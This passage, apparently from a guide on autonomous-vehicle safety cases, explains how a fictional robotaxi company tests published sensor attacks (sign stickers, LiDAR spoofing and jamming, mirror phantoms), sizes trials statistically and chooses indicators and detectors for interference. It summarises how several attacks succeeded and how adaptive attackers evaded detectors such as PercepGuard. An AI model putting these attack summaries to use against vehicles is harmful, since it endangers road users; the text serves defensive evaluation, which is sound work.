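The objection is harder to answer for tracing, because software can follow only recorded links. Before September 2026, nothing in the fictional safety case stated that C2 assumed obstacles without repeating patterns, so a tool would have had no link to follow from the paper to C2. An engineer or a language model had to spot the unstated assumption first. With the assumption recorded and linked, the software can find every claim that depends on it when the next paper on patterned surfaces appears.

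## Testing whether a published attack works on the deployed vehicle

The fictional company now has two open defeaters from *Illusion of Depth*. D1 challenges C2, the claim about stereo distance, and D2 challenges the tests behind C3, the claim that fusion corrects one wrong sensor. To settle them, the company has to try the attack on its own vehicles, because the success rates in a paper come from the researchers' set-up. Many published attacks have done far worse in tests on complete systems than the original papers suggested, but a few have worked every time on a particular product.

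### Why a published success rate doesn't carry over

Many papers measure an attack's success by the share of camera frames in which detection software misses an object. This share doesn't give the chance of a crash, because a vehicle can miss an object in most frames and still stop in time. Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, found that measures of success vary too much between papers to allow comparison of attacks, and that researchers rarely establish whether an attack makes a vehicle behave dangerously.

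Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks that hide stop signs from detection models also make a vehicle fail to stop. They printed signs carrying the strongest published attacks, filmed them outdoors from up to 45 m away, and recorded how often four detection models missed them. Average miss rates ranged from 5 to 71 per cent. They then used the measured rates in a driving simulator that included tracking, planning and braking. In ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, no attack made the vehicle cross the stop line.

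The attacks failed because they worked best at long range. At 30 mph the simulated vehicle needed about 15 m to brake, and between 15 and 20 m one of the models still detected the altered sign in 90.4 per cent of frames. By then the tracker had registered the sign, and it kept tracking it through a few missed frames.

The planner's braking also matters. The distance a vehicle needs to stop, ignoring reaction time, is

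D = v² / (2a)

where v is the speed and a the deceleration. At 35 mph a vehicle that brakes gently, at 3.4 m/s², needs 36 m, while one that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 20 m and can afford to see the sign much later. When Wang and colleagues varied these settings for one attack, gentle braking led to violations in 20 to 50 per cent of runs, depending on the tracker, and hard braking led to none.

However, a complete system doesn't stop every attack. In the same simulator, a published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians led to collisions in an average of 47 per cent of runs, without any improvement to the attack.

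Even a company that uses the same detection model as a paper can't assume the paper's attack success rate applies to its vehicles, because training data change the result. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) tested five versions of one LiDAR detection model, each trained on a different dataset, to see whether they would detect a fake vehicle as real when the sensor varied the timing of its pulses. The attack's average success ranged from 10 to 100 per cent across the versions.

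Sensor fusion may lower the attack's success rate, but the size of the reduction depends on the design. *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu, 2025) reports that, in simulation, attacks often carried over from one model to another and combining cameras with LiDAR gave only limited protection.

### The test ladder

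A company can test an attack in four ways, from the cheapest to the most realistic:

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay on logged data | Whether the software accepts false data, across thousands of recorded scenes | Whether an attacker could produce such data; how the vehicle would respond |
| Simulation | Whether false data would change braking or steering, even at dangerous speeds | Whether the real sensor and the real attack behave like the simulated ones |
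| Bench test of the sensor | Whether real equipment makes the real sensor report false data | Whether an attacker could aim at a moving vehicle; the effect on driving |
| Closed track | Whether the complete vehicle fails | Behaviour in traffic, at high speed or in rare conditions; low failure rates, unless there are many runs |

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), for example, used replay to test OpenPilot, the open-source driver-assistance software. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, they added digital patches to the vehicle ahead in recorded driving videos. When that vehicle was within 20 m, the strongest attack shifted OpenPilot's distance estimate by 34 m on average, compared with 0.3 m for random noise. This is a serious weakness in the software, but the team did not print the patches, and a recorded video can't show whether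 a car would have braked.

Replay is also an easy way to check whether a defence does harm, which a company could miss if it tested the defence only against the attack. One defence that Chen and colleagues tried, which randomly resizes and pads the image, cut the 34 m error to 5 m. But for vehicles 60 to 80 m away in images with only random noise, it raised the average error from 0.14 m to about 24 m.

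Replay testing depends on what the company has logged. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) explains that jamming can leave a point cloud close to random noise, so its proposed defence uses the full waveform of the returning light. A company that stores only finished point clouds can't test that kind of defence on its logs.

Simulation adds the vehicle's response, but small modelling choices can decide the outcome. In their 2023 simulations, Wang and colleagues removed detections at random, at the miss rate they had measured for each distance. Suppose the miss rate is 60 per cent and the tracker discards an object after six consecutive misses. If the misses are independent, the chance that any given six consecutive frames are all misses is less than 5 per cent. On a real road, glare or a particular viewing angle can cause many misses in a row, and the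 tracker would then discard the object more often than in the simulator.

Bench tests show that an attack's effect depends heavily on the LiDAR model. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) reports that electromagnetic interference aimed at five commercial LiDARs switched off two popular models, and that it could hide an object from 5 m away. This is a direct warning for companies that use either of those two models and a reason for companies that use other models to run their own tests.

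Closed-track tests use the complete vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for testing on real hardware that reacts to what it perceives, because an attack that succeeds against a detector can fail against the full system. The test hardware must also resemble the fleet's. *Beyond Crash* (2026) studies patches that lead a vehicle to a destination the attacker chose. It combines simulation with indoor tests on a single-camera model car, in which a phone mounted on the vehicle ahead displayed the patches. The indoor tests show that the attack can work through a real lens, but a robotaxi with LiDAR and a different planner needs its own test.

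The company doesn't have to run every test on the ladder for every defeater. It can test D1 with a parked robotaxi, a patterned board and a surveyed distance, because C2 concerns only what the cameras measure. It can start on D2 by adding steady false distances to logged camera data and checking whether fusion corrects them. If fusion corrects even the largest error the cameras could report, the details of the pattern matter much less. Only testing C1, the claim that the vehicle doesn't hit obstacles, requires a moving vehicle and a soft target.

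### Traffic-sign attacks on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. The study, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, used three methods that add stickers to a stop sign or speed-limit sign to hide it from detection. The cars' software was secret, so the researchers designed each attack on two publicly available detection models and hoped it would also work on the cars. This gave 30 combinations of method, detection model, sign and car. They drove past each altered sign three times and counted the attack as a success if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

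The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign detection, it worked three times out of three. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers for attacks on unfamiliar models.

The success rates in the original papers were a poor guide to which attacks would work. One of the two successful combinations used a method that had carried over only 18.9 per cent of the time in its own paper. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8 per cent, failed in all 30 of its runs, so a company that had tested only that method would have declared the vulnerable car safe.

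Wang and colleagues found that a behaviour they call spatial memorisation probably explains many of the failures. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Object tracking typically drops an object within three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it.

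Sign memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. To hide a sign, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store it, whereas a fake sign has to fool the car only once. If the car has m such moments on its approach, and the attack works with probability x at each, independently of the others, the chances are

hiding: x^m
faking: 1 − (1 − x)^m

If an attack has a 50 per cent chance of working at each of five moments, hiding an object succeeds 3 per cent of the time because it must work at all five, while faking one succeeds 97 per cent of the time because it needs to work only once. A frame-by-frame measure would score both attacks at 50 per cent. When the researchers applied a fuller version of this calculation to attacks designed with complete knowledge of the detection model, one method's hiding rate fell from 56.8 to 6.6 per cent and another's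 from 87.1 to 45.1 per cent.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The one car without memory resisted all 18 attack runs against it, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The researchers describe memory only as one potential major factor.

The low test speed may also have made the attacks less likely to succeed. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph, so an approach from 50 m took about 22 seconds. At 30 mph it takes about 4 seconds. Suppose a car needs to see a sign for one second to store it, and an attack has an 80 per cent chance of hiding the sign in any given second. The attack would then succeed less than 1 per cent of the time at 5 mph, but about 41 per cent at 30 mph. A slow track test can therefore make this kind of attack look much weaker than it would be on the road.

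A robotaxi company can't apply the 6.67 per cent figure to its own fleet either. The tested systems were driver-assistance systems that display signs to a human, whereas a robotaxi may have a map that already includes the stop sign.

### LiDAR attacks across sensor generations

Before 2023, most research on deceiving LiDAR used a single model, Velodyne's VLP-16 from 2016. In a study presented at NDSS in 2024, Sato and colleagues tested nine LiDARs from two generations and found that an attacker could place false points in a chosen shape, such as a car, only on the VLP-16. Most of the newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses, and one gives its pulses a recognisable signature, known as fingerprinting. Manufacturers added these features to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another, but they also prevent an attacker from predicting which pulses the sensor will accept.

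A company with newer sensors could have used this result to argue that the older attacks didn't apply to its fleet. But the same study also introduced an attack that needs no prediction and hides real objects by flooding the sensor with rapid pulses. It removed thousands of points on three of the five newer sensors. In a test with real vehicles, it hid five cars from the detection software for more than ten seconds.

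The other two newer sensors lost few points, for different reasons. One had fingerprinting, which blocked nearly all the false pulses. The researchers had no laser of the right wavelength for the other, so its result shows little about whether it can resist the attack. A company that recorded both results simply as "attack failed" would be crediting the second sensor with a defence that the test did not demonstrate.

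At the same conference a year later, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) presented *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. Their adapted attack removed at least 96 per cent of points in the target area, even with fingerprinting. They also built equipment that could aim at a moving vehicle from 110 m away. Against a car travelling at 60 km/h, the original removal attack succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 m away, which the researchers give as its braking distance.

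The adapted attack succeeded every time until the car was 40 m away. Whether that would cause a crash depends on how hard the vehicle brakes. From 60 km/h, a car braking hard, at about 7 m/s², stops within 20 m. If its planner brakes at 3.4 m/s², the car needs 41 m and could not stop in time for an obstacle that reappeared at 40 m.

The researchers also attacked a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, and the vehicle hit a mock car. According to Sato and colleagues' project page, they ran the removal test at 5 km/h, at night, on a private road, with an older LiDAR. They therefore showed that the attack can work at speed, on newer sensors and against a complete driving system, but they didn't show all three in one experiment. A company with a newer LiDAR can no longer rely on the 2024 result, but the 2025 result doesn't establish that its vehicles would crash.

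### How many clean trials are enough

If an attack fails in every trial, its true success rate could still be above zero. The usual way to express this is a 95 per cent upper bound, which is the highest success rate that would still produce a completely clean test at least 5 per cent of the time. For n clean trials the bound is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
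|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Three runs without a successful attack therefore prove very little. Wang and colleagues argue that they couldn't calculate statistical significance for individual combinations in their traffic-sign study, because all three runs of each combination gave the same result. But this bound can be calculated even when the results don't vary. The true success rate could be as high as 63 per cent for a combination in which the attack never worked, and as low as 37 per cent for one in which it worked all three times. The researchers reasonably point out that each run gave the car several chances to detect the sign, which makes a very different result less likely.

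Adding runs together helps only if they test the same thing. The method that failed in all 30 runs was tested in two versions on five pairings of car and sign, with three runs of each combination. Pooling those runs gives an upper bound of 9.5 per cent on its success rate, but that bound would apply to a random choice among all the combinations, and any one car could be far more vulnerable.

The formula also assumes that trials are independent. Suppose the fictional company prints ten patterned boards and makes 30 passes with each. If success depends mainly on the quality of the print, the 300 passes are closer to ten independent trials, and the bound is 26 per cent. Testing with more boards and vehicles, on more days, is better than making many passes with one board on one day.

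The company should fix the number of trials before it starts. If the attack succeeds once in a planned 299 trials, the company can't keep testing until it has 299 trials in which the attack failed and report only those. A plan that allowed for one success would need 473 trials to support the same 1 per cent bound.

Whether 1 per cent is low enough depends on exposure. If the fleet passed a patterned wall 200 times a day, an attack with a 1 per cent success rate would work about twice a day. The wording of C2, that stereo distance "is right", also allows no failures, and no number of clean trials can prove that there will be none. The company has to add a tolerable failure rate to C2, and justify it, before a test can support the claim.

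### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Even 299 trials in which the attack fails cover only the attack as tested. An attacker who learns that a pattern doesn't work can change it, so the success rate of a fixed attack isn't a stable property of the vehicle the way its braking distance is.

In the stop-sign work, Wang and colleagues found no violations with the published attacks, then redesigned them for the whole driving system, concentrating on the distances at which a missed sign would prevent the vehicle from stopping. The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. For one model at 35 mph, violations went from none in ten runs to ten in ten. At 25 mph, the same attack caused a violation in only one of ten runs, and only after a further improvement. A company that had closed its defeater after the first set of simulations would have had to reopen it after the second.

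A more recent attack targets localisation, the software that works out where the vehicle is by matching LiDAR data to its surroundings. Earlier attacks on localisation often failed in cities and indoors, where there are many features to match. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) changed the shape and timing of the false LiDAR points and achieved much higher success rates in those places. They also proposed a defence that checks the LiDAR position against the vehicle's motion sensors. A safety case that relied on feature-rich streets as protection would need new evidence.

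In adaptive testing, the company's engineers act as the attacker. They know the camera spacing, the matching software and the planner's braking limits, so they can look for the most damaging version of the attack instead of copying the one in the paper. For *Illusion of Depth*, they would adapt the pattern to the fleet's cameras and concentrate on obstacles near the braking distance. They should also test the opposite effect, because a vehicle that resists attempts to hide an obstacle may still brake for one that isn't there, as the sign memory calculation shows.

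The testers also need to know how any added defence works, because a defence that stops only attackers who are unaware of it will probably fail soon after someone describes it publicly.

A successful attack in adaptive testing shows that a weakness exists, but not how often attacks would succeed on the road. An insider with the source code may find a pattern that no outsider would, so the company then has to estimate how much knowledge an attacker would need. If the testers find no working attack, that result is more informative than the failure of the published attack alone, but how much more depends on their effort. Two days of testing by one engineer is weak evidence, while two months by an outside team with full access is much stronger. The company should agree the time, access and expertise in advance, and record them even if the testers find nothing.

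### What gets in the way

Attack code is often unavailable. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three traffic-sign methods, in consultation with the original teams, because none of those teams had published code. When they repeated the original experiments, two methods came within about three percentage points of their published success rates, and the third reached 84.5 per cent, compared with 60.5 per cent in its own paper.

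If a rebuilt attack doesn't work on the researchers' own model, its failure on a robotaxi doesn't show that the robotaxi can resist the published attack. The fictional company should therefore buy a ZED2, one of the cameras used in *Illusion of Depth*, and point it at the same board as the fleet's cameras in every session. If the attack works on the ZED2 but not on the fleet's cameras, the cameras or their software explain the difference. If it works on neither, the engineers probably built the board badly.

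Suppliers may refuse to explain how their sensors process data, and researchers usually can't find out either. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) covers only open-source datasets and models. The researchers informed Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and OnSemi, whose systems they thought might work in a similar way, but those companies had to find out for themselves whether the attack affected their products. A robotaxi company can bench-test a sealed sensor without the supplier's help, but adaptive testing may require the supplier to run trials in its own lab. The company can secure that cooperation more easily in the purchase contract than after a paper appears.

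Track testing is slow. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car for 42 runs, or about three minutes a run. They decided against 30 runs per combination because the light would have changed too much over ten hours or more. At three minutes each, 299 runs take about 15 hours, or five afternoons if the company tests only during three hours of steady light each afternoon. Testing all 24 combinations of four vehicle configurations, three speeds and two lighting conditions would take 120 afternoons.

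To reduce the amount of track testing, the company can use replay and simulation to search thousands of conditions for the few in which the vehicle has the least margin, then test those on the track. The 1 per cent bound then applies only to the conditions tested on the track, and the claim that these are the worst conditions depends on the simulator. A few track runs in conditions that the simulator rated as easy would help check that claim.

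The fleet may also contain several camera revisions and software versions, and each needs evidence. A result for one version can support another if the company can show that the relevant part is identical. The company can't show this for a retrained detection model, because training data strongly affected the outcome in Sato and colleagues' tests. The practical solution is to keep the boards and the replay scenes and run a short version of the test before every software release. This work can take months, and the company has to decide separately whether to restrict the fleet in the meantime.

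### What the test report must say

The company has no standard test protocol to cite. Gupta and Passerone propose common datasets, measures and procedures for testing vision systems, but as a direction for future research. The report therefore has to define its own terms, starting with what counts as a failure.

*RACF* (2026) provides a useful model for testing the whole vehicle. In its stop-sign trials, the car passes only if it brakes and stops within a set safe distance, so late braking counts as a failure even if the car eventually detects the sign. The researchers also record the braking delay and vary how long the attack lasts, because its effect depends on its duration relative to the system's reaction time.

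For D1, which concerns only measured distance, the main entries in a report might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Failure criterion, fixed in advance | Stereo distance wrong by more than 2 m in any frame that the planner uses |
| Tolerable failure rate | 1%, with the reasons |
| Attack tested | Pattern rebuilt from the paper, on 40 separately printed boards |
| Check that the attack works | Every board deceived a ZED2 in the same session |
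| Configuration | Camera revision B with current matching software, on 430 of the 500 vehicles |
| Conditions | Parked vehicle; obstacles at 10 to 60 m; dry weather; daylight and street lighting |
| Result | No failures in 299 trials in each light; upper bound 1% for each |
| Adaptive testing | Two engineers for four weeks, with full access to the software; no failures |
| Explanation | The software rejects a match when several places in the image fit equally well |
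| Not covered | Rain; the 70 vehicles with revision A cameras |
| Raw data | Images, distances and board positions for every trial, including discarded ones |

A failed attempt alone doesn't refute a defeater, so the company also needs to explain why the attack failed. The clean trials show that the attack didn't work, and the explanation gives a reason to expect similar patterns to fail too. The company can test the explanation directly, for example by switching off the rejection step and confirming that the boards then work against the cameras. An assessor should be able to recalculate the result from the raw data and see why the testers discarded any trial.

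In this example the company could mark D1 as refuted for 430 vehicles in dry weather, but D1 would stay open for the other 70 and for rain. When the software rejects a match, the cameras report no distance for that part of the obstacle, and the vehicle has to rely on the LiDAR. The tests for D2 therefore need to cover missing camera distances as well as false ones.

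## Choosing safety performance indicators that could reveal interference

Track tests cover only the conditions the company chose, while the fictional fleet's 500 vehicles drive 100,000 km a day in a much wider range. Their data could show that someone is interfering with their sensors, or that an ordinary fence is having the same effect, but only if the company has decided what to count and how high a count is cause for concern.

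### What makes a measurement an SPI

Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, define an SPI as an evidence-backed metric that "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim in a safety case". The definition has four parts:

- **Metric:** a value such as incidents per million km or maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs.
- **Evidence:** the value comes from measurement, so a failure rate that someone calculated from theory doesn't qualify.
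- **Threshold:** the company compares the metric with a limit, and the answer is true or false. A camera that misses 1 per cent of objects may be good enough or not, depending on the other sensors, so the percentage alone isn't an SPI.
- **Claim:** while the comparison is true, it supports a particular claim in the safety case. When it becomes false, that is an SPI violation, and the claim is false too.

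A number that lacks a threshold or a claim is only a key performance indicator (KPI). Koopman and Kane's example is how smoothly a vehicle corners, which matters to passengers but may be unrelated to crashes.

An SPI also differs from an on-board safety monitor, which watches one vehicle and can make it slow down or stop. Some SPI violations may trigger a similar response, but many involve nothing a single vehicle could act on, and some can be detected only in hindsight, from data across the fleet. Suppose the safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million km. A single incident doesn't falsify that claim, because it may be the one allowed. The fictional fleet takes 1,000 days to drive that far, so its analysts would need years of data to tell an allowed incident from a trend.

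Fratrik and Nneji (2020), in a presentation on UL 4600, list three questions for safety performance indicators (SPIs) to answer: whether the vehicle behaves safely, whether the safety case's assumptions are true, and whether field data look as expected. Interference is most likely to show up in the assumptions and the field data, before the vehicle does anything dangerous.

In the fictional fleet, the number of times the cameras and the LiDAR disagreed by more than 2 m yesterday, which was nine, is a metric. To make it an SPI, the company has to add a claim, for example that such disagreements occur no more than twice per 100,000 km on average. The company needs a figure like this anyway for C3, the claim that fusion corrects one wrong sensor, because the risk depends on how often fusion has something to correct. If the SPI is violated, the company knows that the claimed rate was wrong, but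 not yet whether the cause was an attacker, a dirty lens or last week's software update.

### Leading and lagging indicators

Lagging indicators measure harm that has already happened, such as collisions or injuries. Leading indicators measure events that tend to come before harm, such as near misses or pedestrians that one sensor failed to detect. *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, recommends combining the two because traffic safety statistics alone are not enough.

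Lagging indicators are far too slow to reveal interference. If someone attacks the fleet once per 10 million km and one attack in 100 causes a collision, the fleet would average one such collision per billion km, which takes 27 years to drive. Leading indicators produce data much sooner, but the company has to show that they are related to harm. For example, if fusion corrects every disagreement between the sensors, a rise in disagreements may not put anyone in danger.

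The European Commission, which wants the UN rules to include leading SPIs, presented a study of two candidates in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the study used SHRP2, a large US collection of recorded driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. It measured how well each indicator distinguishes crashes from normal driving, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen crash scores as more dangerous on the indicator than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.883 for distance headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead, and 0.832 for time-to-collision, the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed.

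These are good scores, but they don't show that either indicator can detect interference. SHRP2 covers ordinary commuters driving themselves, so there was no automated perception to deceive. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) explains that an algorithm flagged possible crashes and near-crashes from signs such as harsh acceleration and swerving, and people checked the video. The resulting labels separate dangerous events from normal ones, and an indicator that matches them well still can't distinguish a deceived vehicle from a badly driven one. The AUC also doesn't give the number of false alarms at any particular threshold, which matters a great deal when attacks are rare.

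The more basic problem is that a robotaxi measures headway with the sensors under attack. At 40 km/h, a stationary obstacle 20 m ahead gives a time-to-collision of 1.8 seconds. If a pattern makes the obstacle seem 20 m farther away, the largest shift that Bhupathiraju and colleagues produced, the recorded value is 3.6 seconds, so the indicator would improve while the car was in danger. A phantom object would produce an alarmingly low value on an empty road.

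The UN group's guidance doesn't fill this gap. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would refer manufacturers to five industry documents for help with SPIs, but their titles concern driving performance, behavioural competencies and data logging. A company that wants indicators for interference will mostly have to design its own.

### Six candidate indicators

The table uses the fictional fleet's claims. The company added C5, the claim that the vehicle does not brake hard without cause, after screening *Illusion of Depth*.

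| Indicator | Claim it tests | What it could reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between ranging sensors | C2, and the claimed rate of disagreement behind C3 | Patterned obstacles; a laser that hides objects from the LiDAR; tape on one sensor | Attacks that deceive both sensors in the same way; errors below the threshold |
| Objects that appear or vanish implausibly | C1 if they vanish, C5 if they appear | Spoofing that starts or stops while the vehicle is watching | Obstacles that stay visible at the wrong distance; phantoms that move smoothly |
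| Signs that contradict the map | None yet; needs a claim about obeying signs | Stickers or light that hide or change a permanent sign | Fake temporary signs; every attack that doesn't involve signs |
| Abnormal LiDAR returns or camera exposure | C4 if both sensors are affected at once; otherwise claims about each sensor's accuracy | LiDAR jamming; pulsed light aimed at a camera | Printed patterns; mirrors |
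| Unexplained hard braking | C5 | Phantoms; real obstacles that seem too close | Hidden obstacles; obstacles that seem too far away; gentle stops |
| Repeated events at one place | The claimed rate of disagreement behind C3, road by road | A pattern, projector or laser that stays at one junction | Attackers who move around; tape that travels with one vehicle |

**Sensor disagreement** is the most direct test of C2, but at long range, ordinary matching noise would cause frequent false alarms with a 2 m threshold. The company can let the threshold grow with distance, or count only disagreements that last for a minimum time. A long minimum can miss real attacks, though. Bhupathiraju and colleagues triggered emergency braking with an attack that lasted half a second, which a one-second minimum would have missed.

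The vehicle also has to log each sensor's distance estimate separately, because an early-fusion system may never produce two estimates to compare. Missing estimates need their own count, because a rule that checks for conflicting estimates won't flag cases where the cameras produce none.

Disagreement between sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests that consistency over time could provide more evidence when measurements from a single moment aren't enough, although the study did not test a defence based on this idea. A company that analyses logs after the event can also use measurements the vehicle didn't yet have, taken a few seconds later when it was closer to the obstacle or had passed it.

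**Objects that appear or vanish** are normal in traffic, since a bus can hide a car and then reveal it. The indicator should count only objects that appear where the sensors had just seen empty road, or vanish with nothing in front of them. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes a monitor that flags an object if it keeps appearing and disappearing in successive frames. This monitor works less well against a fake object that stays in view. *ATLAS* (2026), a set of simulated LiDAR attacks for testing perception software, includes a phantom vehicle that appears, stays for about 3.2 seconds and disappears. A check on consecutive frames can catch it only when it appears or disappears, and a robotaxi may have braked by the time it disappears.

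**Signs that contradict the map** can give a warning before there is any danger. If the map includes a stop sign that the cameras missed, the vehicle can stop anyway and report the difference. Roadworks and out-of-date maps will cause most of the alarms. Comparing reports from different vehicles helps distinguish these from interference, because a removed sign is missing for every vehicle that passes, while a hidden sign may reappear when the light or viewing angle changes.

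**Abnormal returns or exposure** can reveal an attack that floods a sensor. For example, the pulsed-light attack on HDR cameras produced severely darkened frames, which are easy to count, but low sun and tunnels also cause abnormal exposure. For LiDAR, *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* states that the false points from jamming are statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the finished point cloud. The company may therefore notice that a whole scan is useless, for instance because walls are missing, but be unable to tell which points are false.

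A check can also rely on a single camera. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the outputs of different models given the same image, such as one that draws boxes around objects and one that outlines their exact shape. An attack that misleads only one of them causes a mismatch. A patterned car would probably not cause one, because both models can recognise it as a car while the stereo software gets its distance wrong.

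Hard braking counts as unexplained when later data show nothing that required it. To make that check possible, the vehicle must keep the raw sensor data from several seconds before and after the event. A threshold based only on deceleration will miss some phantoms. In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) simulated a vehicle turning past a roadside mirror that reflected the LiDAR's beams and created a phantom car. The vehicle stopped in all 20 attack drives, and a following car hit it in all five drives that included one. Each false stop lasted less than two seconds, and the vehicle slowed to about 2 m/s for the turn even without the attack. Stops like these might never register as hard braking, so the company should also count unexplained stops.

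### Detectors that run on the vehicle

Researchers have built software that tries to detect attacks as they happen. Its alarms could serve as the metric for an SPI if the vehicle logs them. A filter that removes a phantom object without logging it protects the vehicle but loses the evidence of an attack.

Some detectors check whether objects obey physical rules. CARLO, an early one, checks whether laser beams have passed through the space an object is supposed to fill. Others check whether objects behave consistently over time. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) introduced 3D-TC2, which predicts objects' positions from their earlier motion and looks for mismatches. It detected more than 98 per cent of fake vehicles but did much worse on fake pedestrians and cyclists.

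*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compares CARLO and 3D-TC2 with a new detector, which tracks clusters of LiDAR points and looks for any that were absent from earlier scans. CARLO flagged 47 per cent of normal scans and 48 per cent of scans with a fake car, so its alarms barely distinguished the two. 3D-TC2 flagged about 20 per cent of normal scans. It caught 98 per cent or more of fake cars but only 48 to 57 per cent of fake pedestrians, depending on the detection model. The ADoPT detector flagged under 10 per cent of normal scans and caught more than 85 per cent of attacks.

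These detectors rely on false objects breaking certain rules, and a mirror phantom breaks few. Its points are real measurements of the sensor's own laser pulses, and it moves smoothly as the vehicle approaches. When Bouferroum and colleagues ran the older detectors on recordings of a real mirror attack, CARLO and ADoPT missed all 191 phantoms. Shadow-Catcher, which looks for the shadow that a solid object should leave in the LiDAR data, couldn't separate phantoms from real vehicles.

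MirrorGuard, their own detector, relies on the physics of reflection. Every beam that forms the phantom crosses the mirror's surface. The mirror is opaque, so a point that seems to lie behind it can't be a direct measurement. The light also reflects off the mirror twice, which makes the phantom dimmer than its surroundings. On nine recordings, MirrorGuard removed 96.3 per cent of the phantom's points, and 98.3 per cent of the points it removed belonged to a phantom. All nine recordings came from one type of LiDAR on a vehicle moving at about 8 km/h. In simulation at 35 km/h, MirrorGuard missed the phantom in two of ten drives, because it needs four scans to confirm a phantom and the vehicle got only three.

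Bouferroum and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the design. Making the phantom about twice as bright reduced the share of its points that the filter removed to 89.3 per cent on the recordings and 81.6 per cent in simulation, though the simulated vehicle still didn't stop in any of ten drives. When they placed a phantom beside a real pedestrian, the filter removed at most 7.2 per cent of the pedestrian's points. The design doesn't cover curved or moving mirrors, or attacks that hide objects.

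PercepGuard has the longest record of tests by other teams. Man, Muller and colleagues, in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, designed it to catch attacks that change an object's label, for example from car to person. It compares the label with how the object moves and how its outline changes. The results depend heavily on the attacker:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Normal driving | Up to 5% false alarms |
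| Attacker unaware of PercepGuard | Up to 99% detected |
| Attacker who knows PercepGuard | 85.6% detected |
| The same, with vehicle speeds added to the check (simulated data) | 99% detected |
| Physical tests with a screen or projector | 43 of 45 detected |
| 147 attack sequences built by another team | F1 score of 0.781 |
| Attack that slightly shifts the boxes around objects | 4 of 400 scenes detected |
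| Attack on drones, designed to stay consistent over time | 2.8% detected |

The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In a test with equal numbers of normal and attacked sequences, 99 per cent detection and 5 per cent false alarms would give about 0.97, so the 0.781 in *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) is a clear drop. That team was promoting a rival defence and said the test sequences were hard to build. The 4 in 400 comes from *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024). Its attack doesn't change labels, so PercepGuard wasn't meant to catch it.

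The drone result from *FlyTrap* (2025) is the most worrying because PercepGuard's 2.8 per cent alarm rate under attack is below its false alarm rate on normal data. If those rates applied to a fleet, a PercepGuard alarm would be slight evidence against this attack.

Some detectors are harder for adaptive attackers to evade. In *VOGUES*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) describe a later detector that examines an object's component parts. They report that evading it took image changes 30 times stronger than in earlier attacks on tracking, and stronger changes are harder to produce on a real road. But a company should treat every published detection rate as applying only to the attacks tested. None of these results shows that a detector would catch the patterns in *Illusion of Depth*, and Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that the existing defences they tried did not catch them.

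### How many alarms in a day are too many

The three calculations that follow use invented inputs. A real company would have to measure its own.

Suppose natural causes such as spray, reflections and striped fences make the fictional fleet's cameras and LiDAR disagree twice per 100,000 km. The fleet drives that far each day, so the company expects two alarms a day. If alarms occur independently and at a constant rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k alarms in a day:

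P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

where λ is the expected number, here 2. Adding up the chances for nine, ten, eleven and so on gives the chance of nine or more, which is about 0.00024.

| Alarms in one day | Chance from natural causes alone | How often that would happen |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 0.017 | Every two months |
| 7 or more | 0.0045 | Every seven months |
| 8 or more | 0.0011 | Every two and a half years |
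| 9 or more | 0.00024 | Every eleven and a half years |

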